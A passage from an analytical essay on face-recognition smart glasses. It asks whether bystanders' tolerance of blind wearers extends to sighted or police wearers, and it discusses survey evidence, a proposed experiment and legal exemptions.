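Disabled people also differ in what they want from such devices. Some would benefit greatly from being able to store and recall information about the people they meet, while others dislike equipment that draws attention to their disability. But the exception bystanders make for disabled wearers depends on knowing about the disability. Camera glasses that look like ordinary Ray-Bans spare a blind wearer unwanted attention, but they also keep bystanders from knowing the wearer is blind. A wearer who wants the extra tolerance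 may have to carry a cane or tell people about their blindness.

### Whether the exception spreads

An exception for blind people counts as attitude transfer only if it also makes people more accepting of the same glasses on someone else. The order of the questions in Ahmed and colleagues' study provides a small, accidental test. People who first saw and answered questions about a visually impaired person wearing the headset then gave a sighted wearer an average rating of 2.47, compared with 2.50 from people who started with the sighted wearer. Seeing the visually impaired wearer first therefore made almost no difference to opinions of the sighted one. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and a few minutes with a questionnaire is much less exposure than years of seeing blind people use such glasses.

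Neither this study nor the Google Glass survey covered police use, and it appears that no one has tested whether tolerance of assistive glasses extends to officers wearing them. The Home Office survey suggests it would extend little, because respondents found even police searches for vulnerable people only slightly more acceptable than searches for suspects. Sympathetic uses by people outside the police would probably affect acceptance of police use even less. They might also cause a backlash if they made people realise that a police officer could name everyone in a crowd by looking at them.

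A survey experiment could cheaply test whether the appeal to disability makes people more accepting of face recognition in smart glasses. Researchers would describe the same glasses to everyone, tell a random half that the glasses help blind people recognise others, and then ask all participants whether they would accept their use by sighted people and by police officers. They should also vary whether the glasses recognise only the wearer's friends or can identify strangers, since approval of the first may not predict approval of the second.

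Sympathy for blind people could affect the law even if it changes nobody's view of other wearers. A legislature that wanted to ban face recognition in glasses would have good reason to exempt blind people, much as San Francisco had to make an exception for iPhones. But one of the interviewees pointed out that a sighted person can pick up the device too, so an exemption for glasses sold as assistive would be open to anyone who bought a pair. If the exemption covered only glasses that recognise people who have agreed to it, blind wearers could still be told their friends' names without strangers being identified.
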